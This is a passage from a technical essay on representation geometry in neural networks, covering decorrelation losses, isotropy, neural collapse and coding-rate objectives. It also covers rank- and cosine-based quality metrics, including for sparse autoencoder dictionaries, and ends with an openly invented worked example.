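Accuracy also rose each time the researchers widened the discarded block. A linear block couldn't produce more than 2,048 uncorrelated units from 2,048 inputs, but this block is non-linear, so decorrelating its output can remove some of the dependence that decorrelating the kept layer would miss. Some dependence may still remain because the loss decorrelates units only in pairs, as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) points out.

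### Preventing collapse and preventing repetition

A network trained only for agreement can succeed by giving the same output for every image, which is called *collapse*. Decorrelation might help because it makes the code efficient, or only because it prevents collapse. The two explanations are hard to separate in Barlow Twins, because it rescales each unit's variance, which already rules out a constant output.

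*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses a loss with three terms, each with a separate purpose. The first is the squared distance between the outputs for two views of the same input. The variance term penalises any unit whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, and the covariance term sums the squared covariances between different units. Constant outputs have zero covariance, so the covariance term can't prevent the network from collapsing to them, and it failed to prevent collapse in the paper's experiments.

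They also added the variance and covariance terms to two other methods, SimSiam and BYOL. In both, one branch of the network predicts the other branch's output, which serves as a target that doesn't adapt to the prediction. This usually avoids collapse. The accuracies below are for ImageNet after 100 passes through the training data:

| Method | Neither term | Variance only | Variance and covariance |
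|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Collapse | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| SimSiam without its predictor and normalisation | Collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| SimSiam | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |

VICReg reached 57.5 per cent with the variance term alone, almost exactly what Barlow Twins reached without its decorrelation term. Decorrelation added another 11 points, so besides ruling out a constant output, it also prevents a milder failure in which the units vary but repeat one another.

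In SimSiam and BYOL, though, adding the covariance term to the variance term lowered accuracy slightly. Bardes and colleagues found that the units in these methods were already only weakly correlated and that the combined objective was hard to optimise. Decorrelation seems to help only when nothing else keeps units from duplicating one another.

A network can satisfy the agreement term by having every unit track the same property, as long as that property survives the distortions. Only the covariance term pushes the network to encode a second one. This differs somewhat from Barlow's argument from efficiency, which starts from a shortage of capacity, because a block of 8,192 units has plenty of capacity.

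### Decorrelation in networks trained with labels

Labels also prevent collapse, because a constant output can't classify anything. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, had already tried decorrelation in this setting. Their penalty, DeCov, is half the sum of the squared covariances between different units in a hidden layer. They compared it with dropout on three sets of photographs:

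| Dataset | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 75.2% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR100 | 38.5% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet | 58.7% | 59.0% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

Training with DeCov always beat training with neither DeCov nor dropout, by between 0.2 and 4.5 points, but dropout did better than DeCov on two of the three datasets. DeCov also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so its benefit seems to come from reducing overfitting.

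In a smaller experiment, Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to read two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test images the two were unrelated. Decorrelating the network's units with DeCov cut the error on the right digit from 3.3 to 2.0 per cent, and on the left from 2.1 to 1.3. It helped because the correlation in the training data was misleading. If the digits had also been correlated in the test images, each would have been useful evidence about the other, and decorrelation might have done harm.

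Dropout also reduced the covariance between units, although it does not explicitly penalise covariance. This does not necessarily contradict Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout favours redundant codes, because the two results concern different quantities. Halving all of a layer's activity cuts the DeCov penalty to a sixteenth but leaves the correlations between units unchanged. Uncorrelated units can also have very unequal variances, so low covariance is compatible with the steep spectra that Marshall and Kirchner found.

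### Isotropy in language models

Activity is *isotropic* if it has the same variance in every direction, as in a whitened code. In language models, a few directions usually have far more variance than the rest, and many researchers have treated this as a defect. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested that view while fine-tuning three small language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT (that is, training them further on particular tasks). They score isotropy from the covariance spectrum of the activity in all layers. The score is 1 if every principal component has the same variance and 0 if one component has all of it. Training then adds

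λ(1 − score)

to the usual loss, so a positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative λ discourages it.

The nine tasks included judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and answering questions about a passage. Discouraging isotropy gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, worse results in five and the same result in one. The average gain was about 0.35 points on a 100-point scale. DistilBERT had both the largest gain, 1.2 points on RTE, and the largest loss, 1.2 points on QNLI. Both tasks test whether one text supports another.

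Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The researchers also chose the best λ for each case, an advantage that ordinary fine-tuning didn't have. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because encouraging isotropy generally made performance worse.

Rudman and Eickhoff explain this by citing a mathematical argument that isotropy and clustering are incompatible goals. For example, a layer with 768 units could place every example of a two-answer task at one of two points, one for each answer. The task would then be easy, and all the variance would lie along one line. Isotropy would require equal variance in the other 767 directions, which don't help tell the answers apart.

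To predict the next word, a language model must make many distinctions between texts. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how spread out a model's vectors for different passages are, using the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. As a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained, its vectors spread out, even for passages that continued with the same ten words. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that pushes these vectors apart, the model predicted text better.

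Both papers measure how spread out examples are, but in different ways. For a large set of unit vectors, the average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. If half of the vectors point one way and half the opposite way, the average cosine is about 0, so the set counts as fully dispersed by that measure. But all the variance lies along one line, so its isotropy score is 0. In Rudman and Eickhoff's tests, penalising the average cosine shifted the mean activity without making the activity more isotropic. Li and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to keep passages from all pointing the same way, which is a much weaker condition than whitening.

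### Neural collapse

A classifier has to ignore the differences between two cats while separating cats from dogs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that long training takes both the clustering within classes and the separation between them to an extreme. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer, the examples of each class converged to their class mean. The class means converged to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between every pair when measured from that point.

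For K classes, the cosine of that angle is

−1/(K − 1)

If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. The class means sum to zero once the overall mean is subtracted, so this expression must be zero, which gives c = −1/(K − 1). The angle between any two class means is therefore 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, about 96 for ten and just over 90 for a thousand.

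If "this image shows a cat" counts as a feature, the class mean for cats is its feature direction. Neural collapse is therefore a result about features as well as examples, and the classifier's readout directions converge to the same vectors. It also has a simple interpretation in terms of coding. Because an image belongs to only one class, any two of K equally common labels have a correlation of −1/(K − 1), which is exactly the cosine between their directions. The class means also vary equally in all K − 1 dimensions that they occupy. So the last layer ends up with a white code for the label that discards everything else about the image. (Whitening normally reverses the sign of a correlation between two features. That rule doesn't apply here, because the labels always add up to 1 and their covariance matrix has no inverse.)

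The symmetry does not reflect how similar the classes are. Cats end up as far from dogs as from lorries, because the three labels are equally distinct from one another. A code based on the correlations in the images would probably put cats and dogs closer together.

Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class, and their exact result depends on this. Suppose class j has a share pⱼ of the images. If the class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, the cosine of that angle must be −pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) for every j, so all the shares must be equal.

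The linear model with weight decay suggests what happens when classes differ in size. Suppose the model is trained to reconstruct the labels of three classes with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The contrast between the common class and the two rare ones has a variance of 0.24, but the difference between the rare ones has a variance of only 0.10. A weight penalty of μ = 0.1 leaves the rare classes 108 degrees apart, and at μ = 0.2 they have the same direction. With equal shares, all three classes would stay 120 degrees apart at either penalty. Real classifiers use a different loss and aren't linear, but the calculation shows how a penalty on weights can merge rare classes first.

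#### Whether collapse helps

In 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error reached zero. The median gain was 0.35 points. But on ImageNet, the hardest of the datasets, two of the three networks lost 1.0 and 2.7 points. Longer training changes much more than the geometry of the last layer, so these figures don't isolate the effect of collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images was associated with worse results on test images or new tasks.

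A more informative comparison comes from *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), which examined two layers of the same network. One layer had collapsed much more than the other. The table gives their errors on the 100 classes used in training, on classifying images from eight other datasets, and on recognising that such images were unfamiliar:

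| Layer | Training classes | Other datasets | Recognising unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collapsed | 13.6% | 84.4% | 69.5% |
| Less collapsed | 16.4% | 57.4% | 90.6% |

The collapsed layer was better at the task it was trained for and at detecting unfamiliar images, which presumably stand out more when the known classes are tightly clustered. It was much worse at new classifications, because these can depend on differences that training had removed. Factors other than the degree of collapse also affect performance on new classifications. In a second network, the less collapsed layer was more collapsed than the corresponding layer in the first network, yet its error on the other datasets was only 41.9 per cent.

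### Expanding the whole and compressing each class

Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, designed an objective that separates classes without merging all the examples within them. It uses the *coding rate*, an estimate of how many bits per example it takes to store a set of vectors with a given precision ε. For m examples in d dimensions, stored as the columns of a matrix Z, the rate is

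R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

Training maximises the rate for all the examples together minus the average rate within each class. This should spread the examples as a whole over as much space as possible while keeping each class in as little as possible. The vectors have a fixed length because the network could otherwise increase the difference by making them longer.

Suppose two equally common classes lie in two dimensions, with ε² = 0.5, the value used in the experiments. If the classes lie along perpendicular axes, coding the whole set takes 1.58 bits per example and coding each class separately takes 1.16, so the score is the difference, 0.42. If both classes lie along the same axis, or both fill the plane evenly, the score is zero.

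Neural collapse would put these two classes at opposite points, which also scores zero. The coding rate depends only on ZZᵀ, which doesn't change when a vector reverses direction, so opposite points get the same score as identical ones. For the same labels, an objective that leads to neural collapse therefore puts the class directions 180 degrees apart, while the coding-rate objective puts them 90 degrees apart.

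The objectives also differ in whether they spread out or cluster the examples within a class. Yu and colleagues proved that, given enough dimensions and precision, the best code places classes in perpendicular subspaces. The examples of each class fill as many dimensions as the theorem allows, with nearly equal variance in each dimension. In a network trained on CIFAR10, each class occupied more than ten dimensions. This spread preserves distinctions within a class that neural collapse would erase.

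This objective was much more robust to wrong labels than cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. With 10 per cent of the CIFAR10 training labels corrupted, the coding-rate network reached 91.2 per cent accuracy and the cross-entropy network 90.9. With half the labels corrupted, they reached 84.3 and 60.4 per cent. The researchers don't know why. A 2026 textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, still presents the objective in essentially the same form.

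### Choosing which distinctions to keep

The coding rate does not determine which examples belong together. The objective pushes cats and dogs apart if they have different labels, but compresses them into one group if both are labeled "animal". When Yu and colleagues trained without labels, they treated the distorted copies of each image as a separate class.

The distortions in Barlow Twins have the same role. Recolouring the two views differently trains the network to ignore colour, which is useful for recognising cars but not for telling ripe fruit from unripe. When Zbontar and colleagues removed some of the distortions, accuracy fell, and they suggest that the choice of distortions controls what the network learns. In all these experiments, the task determines which distinctions a network should spread out and which it should merge, much as Barlow came to think in 2001. Coding theory can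 explain how to arrange the distinctions worth keeping, but not how to choose them.

Spreading representations evenly is best justified when the later task is unknown. *LeJEPA* (2025) proves that representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution if the aim is to minimise the risk on the worst possible task. Its training objective combines the usual term for agreement between views with a penalty for departures from that distribution. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that real tasks aren't the worst possible ones, and that making views agree conflicts with the Gaussian target.

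The conflict arises because disagreement between views adds more to the loss when the vectors are long. For an image whose vectors have length ρ and whose views disagree in direction by an amount D, the added loss is proportional to ρ²D. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the longer vectors to the clearer image (D = 1) produces a total of 8, while giving them to the more ambiguous image (D = 4) produces 17. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter vectors, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian a vector's length is independent of its direction.

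On 100 ImageNet classes, the LeJEPA penalty gave 78.9 per cent accuracy. A penalty that enforced the Gaussian target more strictly gave 80.0, and dropping the requirement that a representation's length be independent of its direction raised this to 81.0. That last version still spread the directions of the representations evenly, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that clustering them helps.

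LeJEPA's success isn't good evidence for isotropy either. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of examples that used only 32 of 64 dimensions, and LeJEPA's test accepted 90 per cent of these batches as isotropic. The vectors of trained LeJEPA networks also occupied far fewer dimensions than were available, so these networks performed well without the isotropic distribution that the proof supports.

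## Geometry as a measure of quality

Researchers usually judge a representation by training a classifier on it for each task they care about and counting the mistakes, which takes labelled data and time. A score computed from geometry alone would need less of both. It would be especially useful for sparse autoencoders, because nobody has the true list of a model's features to compare a dictionary with. Several such scores exist, and they assume that good representations share a recognisable shape. That is a strong assumption, because the best angle between two features can range from 0 to almost 110 degrees depending on the noise.

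### Effective rank and the exponent of the spectrum

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, score a network by its effective rank. They run many images through it and take the singular values σₖ of the resulting table of activity, which has one row per image. If the activity has mean zero, these values are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. Dividing each by their total gives shares pₖ that add up to 1, and the score is

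exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

If ten components vary equally and the rest don't vary at all, the score is 10.

*α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) assumes instead that the variance of the nth component is roughly proportional to n^(−α). It estimates α by fitting a straight line to the spectrum on logarithmic axes. A whitened layer has α = 0, and a higher α means the variance falls more steeply.

For example, a layer whose four components have variances of 144, 36, 16 and 9 has an α of 2, because the variances follow 144/n². The standard deviations are 12, 6, 4 and 3, their shares of the total are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, and RankMe is 3.46 out of a possible 4. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a version that calculates the shares from the variances, which gives 2.43 for this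 layer. Published values of RankMe therefore aren't always comparable.

A high effective rank can help because a linear readout can only combine the directions it receives. A layer that varies along only ten directions can't support a good linear classifier for 1,000 unrelated classes. This benefit stops increasing once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

Two theorems about linear readouts support a moderate exponent, α. The time gradient descent needs to fit N examples grows as N^α, so a steep spectrum slows fitting. With 1,000 examples, moving from α = 1 to α = 2 multiplies the time by about 1,000. A flat spectrum, however, raises the upper bound on the error for new examples. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expected the best representations to have α near 1, as mouse visual cortex seemed to.

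Agrawal and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that neither number can guarantee quality. Shuffling the activity vectors so that every image gets the vector of some other image leaves the spectrum unchanged, but no classifier can then learn anything useful from the layer. A good spectrum is therefore, at best, necessary for good performance.

### Choosing between similar networks

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 11 datasets, using 110 image networks trained with five label-free methods. Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally classified images better. The researchers then used RankMe to choose training settings such as the learning rate. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the networks that each rule selected, for four of the nine settings they tried. SimCLR and DINO, like VICReg, are label-free methods, and temperature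 is a setting in their loss functions.

| Setting | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DINO, student temperature | 64.8% | 64.8% | 53.3% |

Over all nine settings, RankMe's choices were about 0.3 points worse than choices made with labels, and α-ReQ's were 5.7 points worse, mostly because of a few very bad choices. On the other datasets, the two scores led to accuracies within half a point of each other in seven of the nine settings.

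Even here, the network with the highest rank didn't always perform best. When the task was to recognise models of car, the best VICReg network had a lower rank than some of the others. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using RankMe to compare networks trained with different methods.

The original evidence for α-ReQ is weaker than it looks. Across the layers of nine vision networks, Agrawal and colleagues found a correlation with an absolute value of 0.92 between the exponent and accuracy on a set of object photographs. But deeper layers had exponents closer to 1 and were also better at recognising objects, so depth could account for much of the correlation. Their experiments with Barlow Twins are more convincing because they varied the training settings of a single method. There the exponent tracked accuracy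 even where the training loss didn't. On two small datasets, computing the exponent was also about 16 times faster than training a linear classifier. However, their procedure for selecting a model still requires training some classifiers with labels to find which range of exponents is good.

### Comparing networks that differ

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) gave these scores a much harder test, comparing them with accuracy on six datasets for 260 vision models with different architectures and training methods. RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46. But within a single family of architectures, the correlation exceeded 0.6 in 18 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset.

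Some of that success may reflect model size. RankMe can't exceed a layer's width, and wider models in a family are often more accurate. When the researchers divided RankMe by width, only one of the 24 correlations was still significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative. Size can't explain Garrido and colleagues' result, since their networks all had the same architecture. They also measured the block that researchers discard after training, whereas Arputharaj and colleagues measured the layer that is kept, so the two studies test slightly different claims.

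The exponent α did worse. Among models with α below 1, accuracy on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of scenes tended to fall as α rose towards 1, the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues expected. The estimate of α is also fragile, because it depends on which part of the spectrum one fits. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023), an earlier comparison of such scores, notes that the straight-line fit has a reputation for being inaccurate.

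The most consistent score was *intrinsic dimension*, which uses the distances between near neighbours to estimate how many coordinates would describe the activity locally. Accuracy tended to be higher when this number was low, with rank correlations between −0.18 and −0.76. Intrinsic dimension can be low even when effective rank is high. For example, a curve that winds through 50 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its effective rank may be close to 50. However, intrinsic dimension was uninformative for ResNets, a common family of networks, on four of the six datasets.

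The choice of readout can create an apparent link between geometry and quality. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest correlated with accuracy on four datasets when the researchers applied a least-squares classifier to the layer. When they classified each image by its nearest neighbour instead, the correlation almost vanished on three of the four. The ratio affects the numerical stability of the least-squares calculation, so the correlation reflected the solver's performance more than the layer's content.

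#### Language models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models, varying the settings one at a time. They mainly measured the output matrix, which holds the readout direction of every token. Models with a lower loss usually had a higher effective rank, with many exceptions. Models with 28 million parameters and almost the same loss had effective ranks from 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum.

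Larger batches of training text raised the effective rank, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with weaker decay. The effective rank thus reflected how the researchers had trained a model more than how well it worked. The activity of the final layer varied less than the output matrix and didn't reliably predict performance either.

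(In the linear two-feature model, weight decay lowers the effective rank, because it shrinks the weaker component most. That model describes the best final solution for reconstructing features. These networks predict tokens, and Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the opposite effect to the way weight decay balances updates during training.)

Small models in the Pythia family get worse late in training, just as their output matrices lose rank, and earlier researchers had blamed the loss of rank. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training a near-copy of one such model with a different arrangement of its attention layers. The copy neither lost rank nor got worse. When they trained it on less text in smaller batches, its rank became very low but it still didn't get worse, so low rank is not enough to cause the decline.

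These scores can also help find the best layer within one model, which avoids comparing different architectures. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Layers* on text models, using 383 combinations of model, dataset and task. The layer with the highest effective rank was among the three best 43 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the last layer. The figure rose to 52 per cent with an index that combines effective rank, the stability of the spectrum, a mild preference for late-middle layers, and how badly a power law fits. The quality of the fit was more informative than the exponent, and better layers tended to have a worse fit. Always choosing the best layer would have added 3.0 points of accuracy over the last layer, while the index added 1.2 and effective rank 0.45.

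Some researchers have looked for quality in the middle layers, where activity is most compressed. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these layers represented the meaning of sentences poorly and were unusually sensitive to shared wording. Performance improved in later layers, after activity had begun to expand again.

### Expansion and compression during training

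Geometry may be more useful for following one model over time. Li and colleagues measured the last layer of OLMo-2 and Pythia models at many points in training. The layer's effective rank collapsed during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again, while the loss fell almost steadily.

The models learned different things in the two longer phases. During the expansion, their predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text, most closely near the end of that phase. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the later compression, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. Because the rank rises and then falls, a model can have the same rank at two points in training but quite different abilities, so its ability can't be judged from rank alone.

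When developers trained an eight-billion-parameter model further, the rank rose with training on example answers, and rose again with training on pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. It fell with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After this compression, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256.

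Li and colleagues also edited the activity directly. Before the edits, Pythia-1B answered 83.8 per cent of the science questions correctly. Its accuracy was 84.9 per cent when they removed the ten directions with the most variance, and 22.5 per cent, about chance with four answer choices, when they kept only those ten. The largest components of a spectrum can evidently matter very little for a task, and a score based only on variances cannot distinguish these cases.

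The phases needn't reflect anything special about language. A small linear classifier went through the same phases when some classes were much more common than others and the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Removing either condition eliminated the compression. Replacing the usual classification loss with squared error also eliminated it, leaving only expansion. The data, layer width and loss all affect how the geometry changes during training, so a falling rank doesn't mean the same thing in every training set-up.

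Li and colleagues describe their evidence about large models as mainly correlational. Other researchers have since seen parts of the pattern:

- *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same fall, recovery and late fall in Pythia-1.4B, a model from one of the families that Li and colleagues had studied.
- *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses a measure based on information and finds expansion followed by compression in a seven-billion-parameter model, but markedly different behaviour in a one-billion-parameter model.
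- In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a model trained from scratch on time series collapsed and then expanded, whereas one that started from a language model's weights seemed to skip the collapse.

### Low cosines as a sign of a good dictionary

The hardest setting to choose for a dictionary is often how many latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proposes using the average absolute cosine between pairs of latent directions as a guide. The paper tests this on artificial data in which 11 features are active at a time on average. Across five training runs, the average cosine was lowest when the autoencoder used 11 active latents. With more or fewer, the latents mixed features that tended to occur together or to exclude each other.

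A dictionary with too few latents can also mix features, which is known as *feature hedging*. Shi and colleagues list it with splitting and absorption among the documented failures of sparse autoencoders. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary has only one latent for both. The second feature is present in half of the inputs that contain the first, and never appears without it. If the latent points along the first feature, the squared error averages 0.5 over the inputs that contain that feature. Turning the latent 32 degrees towards the second feature cuts this average to 0.19, so training favours a latent that mixes the two.

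A third feature can behave like the first. It is perpendicular to the other two and never occurs with the first, but in half of its occurrences the second feature is also present. It gets its own latent, and the latents for the first and third features both turn 32 degrees towards the second feature. The cosine between these two latents is then 0.28, although the features they represent are perpendicular, so the raised cosine is a real symptom of a bad dictionary.

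The inference depends on the true directions being perpendicular, or nearly so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect mixing to make latents less orthogonal, which is reasonable if the features have little overlap. Their argument covers features with correlated activity, but not features with correlated directions. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.5, subtracting 27 per cent of each from the other makes the two latents exactly perpendicular. Both latents are then wrong, but a search for the lowest cosine would select them over the correct ones.

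*Orthogonality penalties*, such as OrtSAE's, go further and build the preference for low cosines into training. If the features along those same two directions, 60 degrees apart, are never present together, the correct dictionary reconstructs each with a single latent and no error. If the latents have to be perpendicular, the best arrangement turns each of them outwards by 15 degrees. Using one latent at a time then loses 6.7 per cent of the squared length, and avoiding that loss takes two active latents instead of one.

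The same penalty would help with absorption, which can bring the latents for two perpendicular features closer together. But the penalty applies equally when the model itself keeps the two directions close. A good result on artificial features with perpendicular directions is therefore weak evidence that the method works on language models, whose related features often lie close together. A better test would use artificial features with clustered directions and check whether the method recovers the clusters.

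The average cosine can be defended well against much of this criticism. Widespread mixing affects an average over a whole dictionary, whereas real clusters hardly do, just as they hardly affect an average over a whole vocabulary. Suppose 16,000 latents lie in a layer of 1,000 units, where the average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.025. If every latent picks up enough of one common feature to have a cosine of 0.2 with that feature's direction, the cosine of every pair rises by about 0.04. So when the average changes a lot between two dictionaries of the same model, widespread mixing is a more likely cause than real structure.

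This defence works for comparing dictionaries, but not for a penalty that acts on the closest pairs, because that is where the real clusters are. It also doesn't show that the lowest average is exactly right. An average over 128 million pairs will also miss mixing that affects only a handful of latents.

### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids angles and counts features by how much the dictionary uses them. Each latent's share pᵢ is its total activity divided by the total activity of all latents, and the effective number of features is

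F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 count as F = 2.83 features. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition.

In artificial networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a measure computed from the networks' weights. Those networks follow Elhage and colleagues' basic set-up, in which features occur independently, and the formula works less well when they don't. It counts two features that always have the same value as two, although a single unit could carry both without loss. This happens because the formula uses only how active each latent is, not which latents are active together, so it misses redundancy due to dependence. Splitting also raises the count, even though the model is the same. With suitable regularisation, however, the count levelled off as the dictionaries grew, which limits this problem in practice.

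A higher count is neither good nor bad in itself. Training networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their input lowered the count when the task was hard for the network's size. One might expect this, because features interfere less in a network with less superposition, which should make it harder to fool. But when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, the same training raised the count while making the network more robust.

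### How to use a cosine or a rank

A number such as "an average cosine of 0.3" is informative once we know what value to expect without the property in question. Interpreting it takes four steps. Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 16,000 latents for a 1,000-unit layer of a language model. Eight of the latents respond to kinds of weather, and the 28 pairs among them have an average cosine of 0.30. She wants to know whether this suggests that the dictionary has mixed them up.

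She first has to say exactly what she measured, which here is the angles between the directions that the eight latents write into the layer. The readout directions of the same latents could have quite different angles, and she couldn't work out either set from the spectrum of the layer's activity.

The first control is random directions, which in 1,000 dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a single pair rarely exceeding 0.1. For the second, she trains an autoencoder with the same recipe on a copy of the model with random weights, and finds latents that respond to the same weather words. Their average cosine is 0.03. Borobia and colleagues used both kinds of control for cross-talk, where random directions reached the theoretical bound without any training. Here, neither chance nor the recipe accounts for her 0.30, but the excess could still be either real structure or an error introduced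 by the autoencoder.

The third step is to estimate how close the features should be, given how often they occur together. She asks a separate model to label weather and other topics in a large sample of text, because using the latents' own activity would be circular: mixed latents are active together by construction. She then trains small networks to compress those labels through a bottleneck and reconstruct them, as Prieto and colleagues did with words. Across different widths, penalties and passage lengths, the average cosine among the eight weather features is between 0.15 and 0.25. When she shuffles each label separately across passages, which preserves its frequency but removes the correlations, the average falls to about zero.

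So correlations could explain most of the cluster but probably not all of it. She finds that four latents, for rain, snow, fog and hail, have an average cosine of 0.60 with one another. The other 22 pairs average 0.22, which is within the expected range. All four latents are also slightly active in weather forecasts that mention none of them. Perhaps the dictionary has no latent for forecasts and has spread that feature over these four.

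The estimate is too rough to be conclusive, so the last step is a test that doesn't rely on the dictionary's geometry. She trains two dictionaries with 20,000 latents each and the same number active, one with an orthogonality penalty and one without. She then replaces the layer's activity with each dictionary's reconstruction and measures how well the model predicts new text. With the layer's original activity, the model's loss is 2.40.

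| Invented dictionary | Average cosine of the weather latents | Model's loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| Larger | 0.22 | 2.47 |
| Larger, with orthogonality penalty | 0.02 | 2.55 |

The larger dictionary has a separate latent for forecasts, and the average cosine between the four suspicious latents has fallen to 0.22. In the original dictionary, switching off the hail latent made the model less likely to predict both words about hail and words typical of any forecast. In the larger one, it affects only words about hail. The four original latents were indeed mixed, as their high cosine had indicated.

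The penalised dictionary has the lowest cosine and the highest loss. Switching off its rain latent also leaves the model quite able to predict words about rain, because part of that feature is now in the snow latent. If the researcher had chosen the dictionary with the lowest cosine, she would have removed the mixing but also broken up the rest of the cluster, which the model was using.
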